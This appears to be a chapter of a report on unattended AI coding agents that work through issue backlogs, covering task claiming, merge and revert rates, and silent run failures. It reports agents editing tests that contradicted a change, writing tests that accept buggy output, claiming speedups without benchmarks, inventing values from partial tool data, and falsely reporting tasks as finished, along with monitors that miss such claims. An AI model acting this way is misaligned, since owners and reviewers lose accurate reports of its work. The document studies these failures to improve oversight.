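Once a team accepts a scan's finding as real, the finding joins the backlog alongside bug reports, feature requests and failing tests. A scheduled job can work through the backlog too. Each run picks a task, marks it as taken, attempts it, tests the result and hands it to a person, usually as a pull request. Projects reject many pull requests from agents for reasons that have little to do with the code, such as someone else having already fixed the bug.

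### Picking a task and claiming it

The simplest job takes the issue at the top of the list. GitHub Next, GitHub's research group, runs a workflow called the Daily Backlog Burner that takes one issue a day. At that pace, clearing 300 issues would take most of a year, but reviewers would rarely have more than one new change a day to read.

People are more selective about which issues they assign. Microsoft has published ten months of data on Copilot's pull requests in dotnet/runtime, the repository for the core of its .NET programming platform. In October 2025, one of the engineers assigned more than 20 backlog issues to Copilot from a phone, after skimming each one to check that the problem was clear and the fix looked manageable. In a scheduled job, the AI has to make that judgement or rely on labels that people have added.

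Old issues need an extra check, because the code may have changed since someone reported the problem. Among the 464 Copilot pull requests in dotnet/runtime that link to an issue, the median issue was 11 days old, but one in five was more than two years old. Of all 878 Copilot pull requests, 59 contained no changes, typically because the developer had dropped the idea or the agent found nothing left to fix.

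An issue can also be mistaken. One of the birthday issues proposed that .NET should reject certain odd search patterns that it accepted. Copilot made the change neatly and edited the tests that contradicted it. The engineer saw from those edits that the old behaviour was deliberate and closed both the pull request and the issue. A scheduled job should likewise stop for human review if a fix requires changes to tests that used to pass.

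Vague issues tend to produce fixes that address only the symptom. Microsoft found that Copilot's change might miss the root cause when a report gave no detail beyond "X doesn't work". Even a precise report can lead to a narrow fix. A .NET developer reported that a decoder for Base64, a way of writing binary data as text, wrongly ran out of room when the input contained spaces. Copilot fixed only that case and added tests, so the developer had to open a second pull request after noticing other variations of the bug. Teams can reduce these risks by prompting the agent to look for the same mistake nearby and to ask for steps to reproduce the bug if the issue has none.

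After a job chooses an issue, it has to stop other runs from choosing the same one. Most jobs do this by labeling the issue or assigning it to the agent. Khelifi and colleagues describe a small workflow in the KubeStellar project that runs when someone assigns Copilot to an issue marked for an AI fix. The workflow adds one label to accept the issue and another to show that work is under way.

Labels alone don't prevent every duplicate. If two runs read the list at the same moment, both find the issue unlabelled and start work on it. GitHub avoids this in one of its own repositories with a single dispatcher, the Issue Monster, which assigns issues to Copilot one at a time. According to GitHub's *Meet the Workflows* (2026), this prevents the chaos of several agents changing the same code at the same time.

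A claim also needs a way to expire. If a run crashes after labelling an issue, later runs will skip that issue until somebody removes the label. If each run also posted a link to itself in the issue's comments, the next run could check whether it was still active.

### Attempting, testing and handing over

An agent can't test a fix if it can't build the program. When Microsoft began using Copilot on dotnet/runtime in May 2025, a firewall blocked packages that the build needs, and nobody had written down the build commands. Microsoft counts a pull request as successful if someone merged it, and leaves out those still open. The success rate was 38.1 per cent for pull requests from before the first repairs to this set-up and 69 per cent for later ones. Microsoft attributes the increase to better preparation, but the models and the engineers' choice of tasks also improved during the ten months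 that the later group covers.

Some attempts fail because of problems with the vendor's service. *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) attributes 23 rejected pull requests to such problems, including unreachable agents and limits on model requests. Copilot opens its branch with an empty commit (a commit is a saved set of changes), so a run that stops early can leave behind an empty pull request. The next run needs to detect that this work is unfinished, or it will treat the issue as taken.

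Passing tests are weaker evidence when the agent wrote the tests. Microsoft found that Copilot sometimes wrote tests that treated a bug's wrong result as the correct one. Such a test passes until someone fixes the bug. This matters because about two-thirds of the lines in Copilot's merged pull requests were test code. For a bug fix, a useful rule is to run the new test on the old code, where it should fail, and then on the new code, where it should pass.

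The agent's machine may also differ from the machines that run the finished software. In dotnet/runtime, Copilot worked on Linux, so it could write Windows code but not run it. The project's CI system tests dozens of configurations, so a change that passed on the agent's machine could still fail in CI.

A good handover includes the results of these checks and a list of what the agent couldn't test, for the reviewer to use. If the attempt failed, a comment on the issue listing the steps tried is more useful than a broken pull request, and it helps the next run avoid repeating them.

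### Three jobs in dotnet/runtime

The dotnet/runtime repository also has the three scheduled jobs described earlier, which find CI failures, repair them and improve the instructions. They form a complete backlog system in which one job creates the tasks that another carries out.

When the scanner finds a new failure, it files an issue called a known build error. The issue records a signature, which is a piece of the error message that identifies the failure if it happens again. The scanner may then open a pull request to mute (turn off) the failing test. Muting lets other developers' changes pass CI but doesn't fix the fault, so the issue has to exist first and stay open afterwards. Otherwise the team would lose both the test and the record of why it failed.

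The repair job reads these issues on its own schedule. It consults written guides for the relevant part of the code and attempts a fix. It opens a draft pull request if it finds one and otherwise asks the code's owners for help.

Neither the scanner nor the repair job starts the other. They share information through issues, pull requests and the records of earlier runs, which also help them avoid repeating work. If the repair job misses a run, the issues remain for the next one. The drawback is that a mistake in an issue carries over into the repair job's task. In May 2026, a pull request in dotnet/runtime tightened the scanner's instructions to reduce false positives and malformed reports, and added examples of good and bad signatures. A signature that is too general could match unrelated failures, and the repair job might then look for one cause behind several faults. Another pull request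 widened the scanner's search for duplicates to include issues that people had filed without the usual label and reports that the team had recently closed.

The feedback job, which improves the instructions, records in an issue which period it has already covered. When it tried to push the rule about cryptography tests, mentioned earlier, to the repository, the push failed. The system saved the proposal as an issue instead, and a later pull request added the rule to the instructions. Without that fallback, the rule would have been lost with the failed run.

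Khelifi and colleagues use the case as an illustration and don't measure how many repairs worked. Microsoft's figures for dotnet/runtime can't substitute for that measurement, because a maintainer explicitly requested each of the 878 Copilot pull requests.

### Five runs a day on eight repositories

Dan Holloran, a software developer, has a small Mac computer that starts Claude Code at 01:05, 06:05, 11:05, 16:05 and 21:05 every day. Holloran (2026), in *I Let Agents Run Eight Repos for Five Months*, describes how it maintains a blog, several small sites, three larger web applications and some developer tools. One session, the orchestrator, builds a queue in a fixed order:

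1. repair any repository whose main branch fails CI;
2. repair open pull requests that fail CI;
3. answer Holloran's review comments;
4. work on open issues, starting with the highest priority label;
5. turn follow-up ideas from earlier pull requests into new issues.

The order puts unfinished work ahead of new work so that half-done pull requests don't pile up. A broken main branch comes first because it can make every other change look broken too.

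The orchestrator gives each task to a worker, a separate agent with a short brief and a fresh copy of the repository. The worker makes the change and runs the project's checks. It then sends the changed lines to another model session for review and fixes whatever the reviewer finds, repeating both steps until the reply is "No issues found". The reviewer gets the changed lines but none of the worker's reasoning. In Holloran's experience, a model reviewing its own work in the same session mostly agrees with itself.

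The workers use a separate GitHub account that can open pull requests but can't approve or merge them. Holloran gets a review request only after a pull request has passed every CI check. If the main branch is broken, the open pull requests get a "held" label and one dedicated pull request repairs the branch, so that several agents don't each attempt the same repair.

Each issue or pull request is assigned to whoever must act next. Holloran is assigned those that are ready for review, need a decision or depend on a setting that only Holloran can change. The orchestrator numbers open questions in a file so that a later run can report which answer it is waiting for. Each pull request has a comment listing the checks, the number of review rounds and any findings the worker chose to skip, with reasons; Holloran reads the skipped findings first.

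One run in November opened 36 pull requests, and Holloran merged 33 of them within a few hours. That 92 per cent acceptance rate is well above the usual rates for agents. If the merging took four hours, Holloran spent about seven minutes on each merged change, which is plausible for small changes that had already passed CI and a model's review.

This is still a single run, which Holloran picked for its volume. The post gives no totals for the five months and no count of changes Holloran later had to undo. Holloran owns the repositories and decides alone what to merge. Because the system turns its own follow-up ideas into issues, some of the 33 changes may have been improvements nobody had asked for.

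### How many pull requests projects accept

*Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) is the largest comparison with human work. It covers 37,623 pull requests from December 2024 to July 2025, 33,596 from five agents and 4,027 from people, all in public repositories with more than 100 stars. Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026) provide newer data in *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, which follows pull requests in popular Python repositories until 20 November 2025, including 9,428 from the same five agents.

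| Author | Merged, to July 2025 | Merged, Python, to November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 82.6% | 90.0% |
| Cursor | 65.2% | 53.8% |
| Claude Code | 59.0% | 75.8% |
| Devin | 53.8% | 37.8% |
| GitHub Copilot | 43.0% | 69.4% |
| People | 76.4% | about 85% |

The two columns don't show a trend, because they cover different repositories and the newer one counts only pull requests that someone had merged or closed. Both also draw on the same public collection, AIDev, so they are not independent. Codex leads in both, but its lead may come partly from the projects that use it. When Mazloomzadeh and colleagues adjusted for differences between repositories, Claude Code had the highest estimated probability of a merge, though the difference from Codex was too small to rule out chance.

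In Microsoft's data, which run to March 2026, maintainers of dotnet/runtime merged 67.9 per cent of the Copilot pull requests they had decided on, compared with 87.1 per cent of those from Microsoft's own developers and 79.7 per cent of those from outside contributors. Copilot's monthly merge rate rose from 41.7 per cent in May 2025 to about 71 per cent in early 2026. Across seven .NET-related repositories, its overall rate was 68.6 per cent.

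These rates probably overstate how well an unattended job would do. A person started most of the pull requests in these datasets, after choosing a task that seemed suitable for an agent. People also helped to finish the work. In dotnet/runtime, they added commits to 52 per cent of merged Copilot pull requests, while a second person added commits to only 10 per cent of merged human pull requests. Copilot pull requests succeeded 86 per cent of the time with human commits and 55 per cent of the time without them.

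A stricter measure is how often the agent's first attempt was good enough. Of the 788 Copilot pull requests that maintainers either merged or closed, they merged 158, about one in five, with no comments or with no further commits after a person first commented. The success rate of a scheduled job with no one to guide it should fall between this figure and the 55 per cent, unless its tasks are easier. Even 55 per cent may be too low for some jobs, since engineers used many of the rejected attempts only to explore an idea.

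GitHub has published some figures for workflows that find their own tasks, though it chose which to report and they come from one of its own repositories. Another part of GitHub's *Meet the Workflows* describes Typist, a workflow that looks for ways to improve type definitions. Its 57 reports led to 22 issues and 25 pull requests, of which maintainers merged 19, or 76 per cent. A workflow that mines discussions for tasks had 60 of 105 pull requests merged, and one that tests the documentation from a beginner's point of view had 9 of 21. GitHub says the last rate was the lowest because the work was exploratory and some of the proposed improvements were too ambitious to make straight away.

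The choice of denominator can change these rates a lot. GitHub reports a merge rate of 100 per cent for a daily workflow that suggests better tests, but only 13 of the workflow's 19 issues (68 per cent) led to a merged change. For Typist, 57 reports led to 19 merges, or one in three. A team that has to read the reports and issues as well as the pull requests should count all of them.

### Why projects reject them

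Rejection is a poor measure of how often an agent's code is wrong. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) classified 600 rejected pull requests by hand and found incorrect code in 3 per cent and incomplete code in 2 per cent. In 31 per cent, the problem was with the pull request as a whole, such as duplicating other work. Many others closed without a meaningful response from a person.

Studies that define failure more broadly report higher failure rates. *Why Are AI Agent Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* (2026) classed 15.3 per cent of unmerged bug fixes as incorrect or incomplete. In a sample of 353 rejected pull requests, *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) attributed 35.7 per cent of rejections to the agent and 31.2 per cent to workflow reasons, such as duplicates and inactivity. The remaining 33.1 per cent had no clear explanation, so the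 agent's share could be from 36 to 69 per cent. *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* (2026) found no clear reason for 67.9 per cent of its sample, which included pull requests written by humans.

These silent rejections are a bigger problem for a scheduled job than for a developer, who can ask why a pull request was closed without comment. An agent in a fresh session finds only a closed pull request and an open issue, so it may try the same fix again. Some projects also close inactive pull requests automatically, which puts the issue back in the queue even though nobody has judged the fix. One sensible rule is to let a job retry an issue only after a person has commented on the earlier attempt.

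### What happens after the merge

To estimate how often merged changes turn out badly, Kraishan looked for commits that reverted (undid) earlier work within 90 days of each merge. The revert rate was 11.5 per cent for people, 6.1 per cent for Codex and 14.5 per cent for Devin. Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code were between 10.5 and 12.5 per cent, too close to the human rate to distinguish from it.

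Microsoft found far fewer reverts in dotnet/runtime, where 3 of 535 merged Copilot pull requests (0.6 per cent) and 33 of 4,251 others (0.8 per cent) were reverted. The difference from Kraishan's figures may come largely from the method. Microsoft looked for pull requests that named the change they were reverting, while Kraishan checked the most heavily changed file in each pull request for any later commit with a revert-style message. As described, Kraishan's method would also count commits that undid somebody else's change to the same file, which would happen more often in busy files. It would miss cases where a developer rewrote the code without calling it a revert. About 71 per cent of the agents' pull requests in Kraishan's data also came from repositories outside the human sample, which weakens the comparison between agents and people.

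Kraishan also measured rewrites by counting later commits to the same file per 100 lines of the original change. The median was 0.5 for Claude Code and 5.3 for people, but most of Claude Code's apparent advantage comes from the size of its pull requests. Its median pull request changed 495 lines, while the human median was 52. Three later commits would give a score of 0.6 for the larger change and 5.8 for the smaller one.

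In a newer study, *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, Xia and Miller (2026) tracked individual lines of code in 182 repositories from May 2025 to May 2026. Later commits changed or removed agents' lines at about the same rate as human lines, but within 180 days bug fixes had altered 4.0 per cent of the agents' lines and 2.7 per cent of the human ones. Agents made close to half of the fixes to agents' code, and people made the rest. Agents' code needed more upkeep in projects that merged more changes without review.

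Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, tested how far such results depend on the method. They ran 88 analyses on 854,139 lines from 2,802 merged pull requests, varying choices such as how to track a line that moves. Code from agents that a developer supervises, mostly Copilot, generally lasted longer than human code. For Devin, which works with less supervision, 15 of 22 analyses showed that developers changed its code sooner than human code when every line counted as independent evidence. But one commit can change thousands of lines. When the researchers grouped lines by repository to account for this, only 3 of the 22 analyses showed a difference, no more than chance would produce.

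When Rahman and colleagues repeated Xia and Miller's analysis on this code, the result about bug fixes depended on how they classified the commits. There is therefore some evidence that agents' code needs more fixes, but it is not conclusive, and there is no good evidence that projects discard agents' code sooner overall.

None of these measures shows that a change was worth making. Unused code can remain unedited for years, and people rarely revert unnecessary tests. A person's request for a change is evidence that at least one person wanted it. Changes from a job that generates its own tasks lack even that evidence, so the job's owner should check from time to time whether anyone would have missed them.

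### Which tasks to delegate

Microsoft's figures for dotnet/runtime give the clearest breakdown by type of work:

| Task | Copilot pull requests | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Removing and cleaning up code | 77 | 84.7% |
| Writing tests | 99 | 75.6% |
| Restructuring code | 86 | 69.7% |
| Fixing bugs | 317 | 69.4% |
| Documentation | 52 | 68.1% |
| Updates and upgrades | 44 | 67.4% |
| New features | 131 | 64.5% |
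| Improving performance | 46 | 54.5% |

Clean-up work suits a scheduled job because the instruction can be exact and a wrong result usually breaks the build, but the work still needs a check for completeness. When an engineer asked Copilot to remove some obsolete settings, the agent searched only part of the repository and missed many in the tests. It found the rest after the engineer told it to search everywhere.

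Small tasks succeed more often than medium-sized ones. Copilot's success rate was 80 per cent for changes of up to 10 lines and 64 per cent for changes of 101 to 500 lines. It rose to about 72 per cent for changes of more than 1,000 lines, probably because many of the largest changes were repetitive work that engineers had defined carefully. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites a study that found lower merge rates for larger changes with every agent it covered. For a scheduled job, a limit of about 100 changed lines would be a reasonable starting point, with exceptions for mechanical edits.

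In the Python repositories that Mazloomzadeh and colleagues studied, agents most often worked on documentation, dependencies (the outside libraries a program uses) and tests. Changes that implemented new functions or connected a program to a language model had some of the lowest merge rates. Changes to licences and to the handling of access tokens had some of the highest merge rates, but there were few of them and a mistake can have legal or security consequences, so the high rate is a weak reason to automate such work.

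Design decisions are best left to people. One of the birthday issues asked Copilot to switch an internal function to a cryptography library built into Windows. The agent mixed the Windows code with code for other systems, couldn't test the result on Windows, and made some finished programs larger. The maintainers closed the pull request after more than 20 commits. Microsoft also avoids giving Copilot most low-level C++ work and code for systems the agent can't run.

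Performance work can be delegated if the job measures the result. Copilot would claim that a change doubled the speed without testing it, so dotnet/runtime doesn't merge performance changes without benchmark results. The team taught the agent to request benchmarks from an existing bot and read the results. After disappointing results in one case, the agent found that its approach was flawed and tried another. Maintainers eventually closed the pull request, but the benchmark had exposed the flaw before anyone merged the code.

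## Runs that fail without anyone noticing

A nightly job that opens no pull request may have found nothing to do, lost access to the issue tracker, or failed to start the agent. The job's history can look the same in all three cases.

### What a run's status covers

Anthropic's status for a scheduled run describes only how the session ended. If the network blocks a request or a connector's tools are missing, the run can still count as "Succeeded", and only the transcript will show the problem. For example, if the two o'clock job can't reach Linear, the agent may try twice, write that it couldn't read the bug list and end the session normally. The run history will then show the same status as on a night when the agent fixed a bug.

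The other statuses can also mislead. "Failed" includes sessions that somebody archived before the run started. Archiving the session of a successful run changes its status to "Cancelled", so an owner who tidies up old sessions lowers the job's apparent success rate. Claude Code's command-line program can read the log and explain why a run did nothing, but only if an owner suspects a problem and asks.

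*GH-AWTrace* (Khelifi, Li and colleagues, 2026) archived 562,877 execution logs of GitHub Agentic Workflows from the 90 days up to 21 September 2026. Scheduled runs produced 44.9 per cent of these logs, and 78.9 per cent of the 6,040 workflows with logs had scheduled runs. Runs that GitHub marked as failed produced 31.7 per cent of the logs.

Khelifi and colleagues warn against blaming the agent for every such failure. In one example, the failure scanner in dotnet/runtime had just identified a new fault when the model provider rejected its login. The software around the agent retried once, was rejected again and ended the run. In another, a triage agent couldn't read its issue because a security policy had filtered it out. An error message doesn't prove that a run failed, either. In Microsoft's PowerToys repository, an agent lacked permission for the command it had chosen to publish a triage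 summary, then reported publishing it another way.

The 31.7 per cent rate covers all triggers, and the researchers give no separate rate for scheduled runs. Busy workflows also have a large influence on it, since the average workflow has 93 logs and the median only 16. Another 1,070,338 downloaded archives contained no log files. The researchers checked 2,900 of these and found that 2,699 showed only skipped jobs.

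In *Why Agentic Workflows Fail*, Li, Bahsoon and Chen (2026) also found many causes outside the model. They classified 1,196 failures that developers had described on GitHub, in material collected up to mid-2025. The failures clustered around tools, outside services, infrastructure and the execution of actions, while the research literature concentrated on planning and reasoning. Part of the difference may be that poor plans are harder to notice, because they often don't leave an error message as a broken connection does.

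Several products have recorded runs as successful when the work wasn't done, which leaves the owner with no failure to investigate. Software often judges a run by its exit code, a number that a program returns when it ends, with 0 meaning success. *gh-aw treats a comment-based review verdict as successful* (samuelkahessay, April 2026) reports a case in GitHub Agentic Workflows (gh-aw). A review agent couldn't read the code because its connection to GitHub had crashed and its other tools had no login. Its instructions required a verdict, so it requested changes and cited the tool errors as the reason. The software checked only for an exit code of 0 and at least one output, so the pull request showed a completed review, and a mistaken approval would also have been accepted.

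GitLab's *Tool error propagation differs on a per tool basis* describes a related fault in the company's own agent software. GitLab refused an agent's attempt to create a merge request (GitLab's term for a pull request). The tool caught the error and returned it as ordinary text. The surrounding software searched that text for five known error phrases, found none and recorded a success. The workflow then continued without a merge request.

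Some silent failures happen because nobody is in the session. Sanaei's *fix(ci): make the review bot post its findings and acknowledge mentions* describes a review agent in 3x-ui, a control panel for proxy servers. The agent started several helper agents in the background and ended its turn to wait for them. A chat session would have stayed open, but the unattended run ended with the turn, so the helpers' findings were lost and the job still reported success.

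### When the agent's own report is wrong

An agent can also finish normally and report something untrue. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) tested this in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* by giving agents 30 tasks involving real files, small databases and a local web server, and making one tool fail in each run. Across 2,100 runs with four models, the final answer was correct in 45.6 per cent. In 37.1 per cent, the agent said that it lacked the data or gave no result. In the remaining 17.3 per cent, it stated a wrong or unsupported value as fact.

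Tools that returned only part of the data led to the most invented answers, 38.3 per cent. In one run, a tool returned half the rows of a table, and the agent added them up and reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of $48,750. When the operating system refused access to a file, agents admitted the problem or gave no result in 78.1 per cent of runs. A refusal is harder to mistake for a valid result than an incomplete table is. When a tool returned partial or corrupted data, agents repeated the call at most once in 91 per cent of runs.

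A backlog job that receives only the first 50 of 200 issues could therefore pick its "top" bug from those 50 and end normally. A security scan that receives half the files could report that it found nothing and also end normally.

Stronger models may do better, since none of the four was among the best available in late 2026. But even DeepSeek-V4, which had the lowest overall rate of invented answers (5.5 per cent), invented them in 27.2 per cent of its runs with partial data.

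*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examines agents that claimed to have finished a task when the system's records showed otherwise. In simulated customer service for an airline and a shop, 45 to 48 per cent of failed conversations ended with such a claim, compared with 3 per cent for a telecoms company. The difference may be because the simulated telecoms customer could check the state of the system, but the study included only one such setting, with 15 cases. In separate tests, agents using older models wrote code to operate personal apps. They recorded success in 1,425 of the 1,879 failed attempts for which they recorded any outcome.

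### Twenty-two incidents in eight weeks

*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes silent failures in a working personal assistant that runs about 40 scheduled jobs on one Mac. The jobs collect notes and news and send Wu summaries by chat message. Between 9 April and 2 June 2026, Wu documented 22 incidents in which part of the system failed while every automatic indicator showed normal operation. By the end of the study, the system had 4,286 automated tests and 827 further checks on its configuration and behaviour.

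Wu sorted the incidents into five classes by how the error escaped attention:

| Class | Incidents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quirks of the production machine | 1 | A text tool on the Mac stopped at a malformed character, which disabled a monitoring script for seven days |
| Wrong assumptions in the code | 4 | A program looked for a settings file in three places, but the file was in a fourth |
| Errors lost or stripped of their cause | 5 | A used-up quota reached Wu only as "502: Bad Gateway" |
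| Errors turned into invented content | 4 | An error page became a report about a platform crisis |
| Skipped steps and blocked diagnostic tools | 8 | A finished daily job never ran because nobody had added it to the timer |

Wu reports silences of between 13 hours and 60 days, although the paper also describes a nine-hour outage that triggered no alarm. The 13-hour silence began when an agent saved some notes in a file called `HEARTBEAT.md`. If that file contained any text, the system instructed the model to answer with a short code when nothing needed attention. The model answered every message Wu sent with this code, but another program removed the code from outgoing messages, so Wu received nothing.

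During the 60-day silence, macOS was blocking backups to an external disk. Wu tested and rejected six explanations over several weeks. The same restriction blocked the diagnostic tools, which returned empty results that the system recorded as normal. Wu now saves each tool's error messages separately, so that finding nothing and lacking permission to look appear as different results.

The report about a platform crisis came from a nightly job that looks for connections across about 290 notes. The error went through six steps:

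1. Text collected from the web contained a malformed character. The program crashed while writing its request to the model and left the request incomplete.
2. The next program rejected the request with the error "HTTP Error 400: Bad JSON".
3. The job's logging function printed the error on standard output, the channel for a program's results. Diagnostics belong on a separate channel, standard error.
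4. The calling script captured everything on standard output and stored it as information from the notes.
5. A second call to a model received the stored errors with an instruction to find patterns across subjects. The model wrote an analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis", although nothing of the kind had happened. Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models.
6. The system sent the analysis to Wu as a routine summary.

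Wu added several defences, the most important of which was adding `>&2` to the logging command. This sends the command's text to standard error, where the calling script doesn't collect it. Wu also added an instruction to the job's prompt not to invent facts, but treats this as a last resort. Kaynar and colleagues found that a similar instruction cut invented answers from 17.3 to 13.7 per cent overall but didn't help with partial data, where the rate rose from 38 to 40 per cent. Nothing prompts an agent to apply the instruction if it hasn't detected the gap in its data.

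A person reading the output caught roughly 70 per cent of the silent failures, typically because a summary looked shallow or hadn't arrived. The tests caught almost none because Wu's collection left out any problem that a test had caught early, so the figures don't show how many failures the tests prevented.

The collection also leaves out failures that nobody has discovered, some of which may have lasted longer than 60 days. Wu classified the incidents with Claude, which had helped build the system and drafted the paper, and they used no independent coders. This system also had one attentive owner who read its output every day. The owner of a code job whose pull requests sit unread for a week would have fewer chances to notice a fault, so 70 per cent is a poor guide to what other teams would catch.

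### An overnight job that started no agents

*While the human's away, do the agents slip into foul play?* (Yuvanelis, 2026) describes a smaller case in enough detail to reproduce. The job starts coding agents overnight, pushes their commits to the remote repository and writes a report for the morning. One morning the report's headline read as a quiet night with no tasks ready to run. Under it were twelve lines about an agent having committed work the job couldn't push.

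No agent had started, because the agent's program file had moved the day before and the launcher couldn't find it. The job checked only once a minute whether each agent was still running, so it recorded every failed start as a one-minute session. Twelve of these waits made up 720 of the 726 seconds in the report. Nothing marked the tasks as attempted, so the job tried the same two projects six times each, until it reached its limit of twelve sessions. The headline was wrong apparently because the job counted its sessions in one process and wrote the headline in another, where the count was still zero.

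The "push failed" lines came from a faulty comparison. Each agent worked on a new branch, and the job compared the latest commit on that branch with the latest commit on its remote copy. A difference was supposed to mean that the agent had committed something that still needed pushing. But a new branch has no remote copy, so Git returned an error. The script discarded the error and substituted the word "none", which never matches a commit identifier, so the comparison always found a difference.

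In simplified form, the old and new checks are:

```
OLD
if latest commit differs from remote commit (or "none"):
    report "push failed"

NEW
if latest commit differs from the commit before the run:
    report "committed"
else if the run took less than 30 seconds:
    report "failed to start"
else:
    report "no changes"
```

Yuvanelis tried both checks with three commands in place of the agent:

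| Command | Old check | New check |
|---|---|---|
| A program that doesn't exist | Push failed | Failed to start |
| A program that makes a commit | Push failed | Committed |
| A program that succeeds at once and changes nothing | Push failed | Failed to start |

The old check returns the same result every time, so it provides no information. The new one detects commits but gets the last case wrong, because it treats any quick run without a commit as a failed start. Also recording the exit code would help, since a Unix shell returns 127 when it can't find a program and 0 when a program succeeds. Even then, an agent that spends ten minutes trying to reach a blocked service would appear as "no changes".

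The same "push failed" line had appeared two nights earlier for twelve sessions in which agents really had run, and Yuvanelis hadn't questioned it. The next night's agent wrote a fix, but the job was already running the old script, so the fix took effect a night later. The job then opened its first two merge requests, five days after Yuvanelis had rebuilt it to open them.

### Checking the result

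Sanaei fixed the review agent in 3x-ui by making the job check for the expected result, whatever the exit code. A step at the start of the job records the time. A step at the end searches the pull request for a comment that the bot's account has posted or updated since then, or an earlier one that refers to the latest commit. If it finds neither, the job fails.

This check would catch a run that lost its findings, but it would have accepted the comment in which samuelkahessay's agent posted its tool errors as a verdict. It would also accept a comment from another automation that uses the same account. A stronger check would require the review to name files that appear in the change. For the two o'clock job, the check could confirm that a new pull request exists, contains changed files and links to the bug.

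The check also has to allow for other acceptable results. In one of Microsoft's Azure repositories, a weekly workflow examined 49 pull requests and drafted new rules for the agent's instructions. According to Khelifi and colleagues, the repository's settings prevented the workflow from opening a pull request, so it saved the changes on a branch and described them in an issue. A maintainer later refined and merged them. A check for a pull request alone would have counted this useful run as a failure.

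Asking a second model whether the agent finished is easier to set up but less reliable. Advani tested how well five models could tell false claims of success from real ones. The best scored 0.64, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. The models tended to accept a confident closing message as evidence. When 10 per cent of conversations could be reviewed, the best model found 13 per cent of the false claims, and a simple classifier based on word patterns found 72 per cent. However, half of the classifier's warnings were false alarms, and it needs training examples from the team's own kind of work. The five models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may do better, but Advani recommends checking the state of the system directly when the stakes are high.

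Kaynar and colleagues had more success by combining a second model with ordinary code. The code looked for the answer's main values in the tool results and recalculated totals. If something didn't match, the agent had one chance to revise its answer. Correct answers rose from 45.6 to 56.3 per cent, and invented ones fell from 17.3 to 10.8 per cent. The second model was stronger than the agents and added about six calls to a typical run of 11 steps.

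When the agent received only partial data, invented answers fell only from 38.3 to 32.1 per cent. A total calculated from half the rows matches the rows the agent received, so the code detects no error. A separate count can reveal that data is missing. For example, a backlog job could query the tracker for the number of open issues and compare it with the length of the list it received.

The software should then stop the run if the numbers disagree, because a warning to the agent may not be enough.

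In *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026), agents that received a plain warning about a suspect count still reported the count in 64.4 per cent of runs. The choice of model mattered much less when the surrounding software determined what happened to the suspect result.

### Alarms for a job nobody watches

Yuvanelis requires a report even on nights when the job finds nothing, so a missing report means the job has failed. GitHub applies the same idea to each run of an agentic workflow. An agent that finds nothing to do must call a tool named `noop` and explain why. According to GitHub's *Safe Outputs*, GitHub treats a run that ends without any output as a failure and opens an issue by default. It ignores placeholder messages such as "test", because agents sometimes call the tool to try it out.

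A report that there was nothing to do overnight shows that the job ran, but its explanation may be wrong, as it was in Yuvanelis's case. GitHub warns that a `noop` doesn't confirm that the agent completed its task. A more useful report would include numbers counted by the surrounding software, such as "read 212 issues, 0 matched the rules". If the number of issues read drops to zero overnight, the owner has a reason to investigate.

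Teams can also switch off alarms they need. To reduce noise from temporary faults, GitHub suggests a setting that stops `report_incomplete` signals from opening issues. The triage agent that couldn't read its issue sent this signal. With that setting, a permanent block could stop the job every night without opening an issue. A safer rule would raise an alarm after three such failures in a row.

A job that never starts can't send a report, and its owner may not notice one missing email. A second timer on another system can raise an alarm if the report hasn't arrived by a set time, such as eight in the morning. Wu now uses a similar arrangement for the monitoring script that had stopped for seven days. The script updates a file whenever it runs, and an independent job checks the file's age.

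The alert also needs a channel that still works when the job fails. Wu's nine-hour outage was in the gateway, the program that relays messages to the owner. A quiet-hours filter blocked both alert channels, including the one for emergencies. A second program logged a warning but alerted no one, and a restart script reported success without checking that the gateway worked. Wu now sends gateway failure alerts through a channel that doesn't use the gateway. A job whose GitHub login has expired can't report the problem by opening a GitHub issue, so that alert should go by email or chat with a separate login.

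Owners can test an alarm by causing the fault it should detect. Wu does this for every new check and then restores the system. When one new check passed but should have failed, Wu discovered that 67 existing checks had tested nothing for months. The program that ran them read the wrong field of a settings file, so it ran an empty instruction instead of their code and recorded a pass each time. For the two o'clock job, an owner could rename the agent's program one night, withdraw its access to Linear on another, and give it an empty bug list on a third. Each change should produce a different message.

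Even tested alarms cover only the faults that somebody has thought of. Wu reviewed the first 15 incidents and concluded that the checks in place at the time could not have fully caught any of them. In 12 cases, no check covered that kind of problem. The checks added afterwards would at least partly block a repeat of 13 of the incidents. These are the owner's judgements, but they suggest that checks work better against repeats than against new faults.

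To find new faults, Wu spends 30 minutes a week reading the system's output as an ordinary user would, with no coding allowed. The owner of a code job could read two randomly chosen transcripts a week, including some from runs marked as successful. If one run in ten fails silently and the owner recognises the failure when reading it, the owner has about a 65 per cent chance of finding one within five weeks and 88 per cent within ten. A fault that affects every run would show up in the first transcript.

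## How errors build up from one run to the next

A mistake that gets into the code, the agent's notes or its instructions is still there the next night, and later runs may build on it. Other mistakes, such as misreading a bug report, may waste the rest of a run but don't carry over, because each night's session starts afresh.

### A hundred steps at 99 per cent

If each step of a run succeeds 99 per cent of the time, the chance that 100 steps all succeed is 0.99 to the 100th power, or about 37 per cent. This assumes that errors are independent and that the agent never corrects one. Coding agents correct some of their errors by running the tests, reading the failures and editing again. If the tests expose nine in ten bad steps and the agent fixes all of those, only 0.1 per cent of steps leave an error behind, and the chance of a clean run rises to 90 per cent. If the tests expose only half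 of the bad steps, the chance is 61 per cent.

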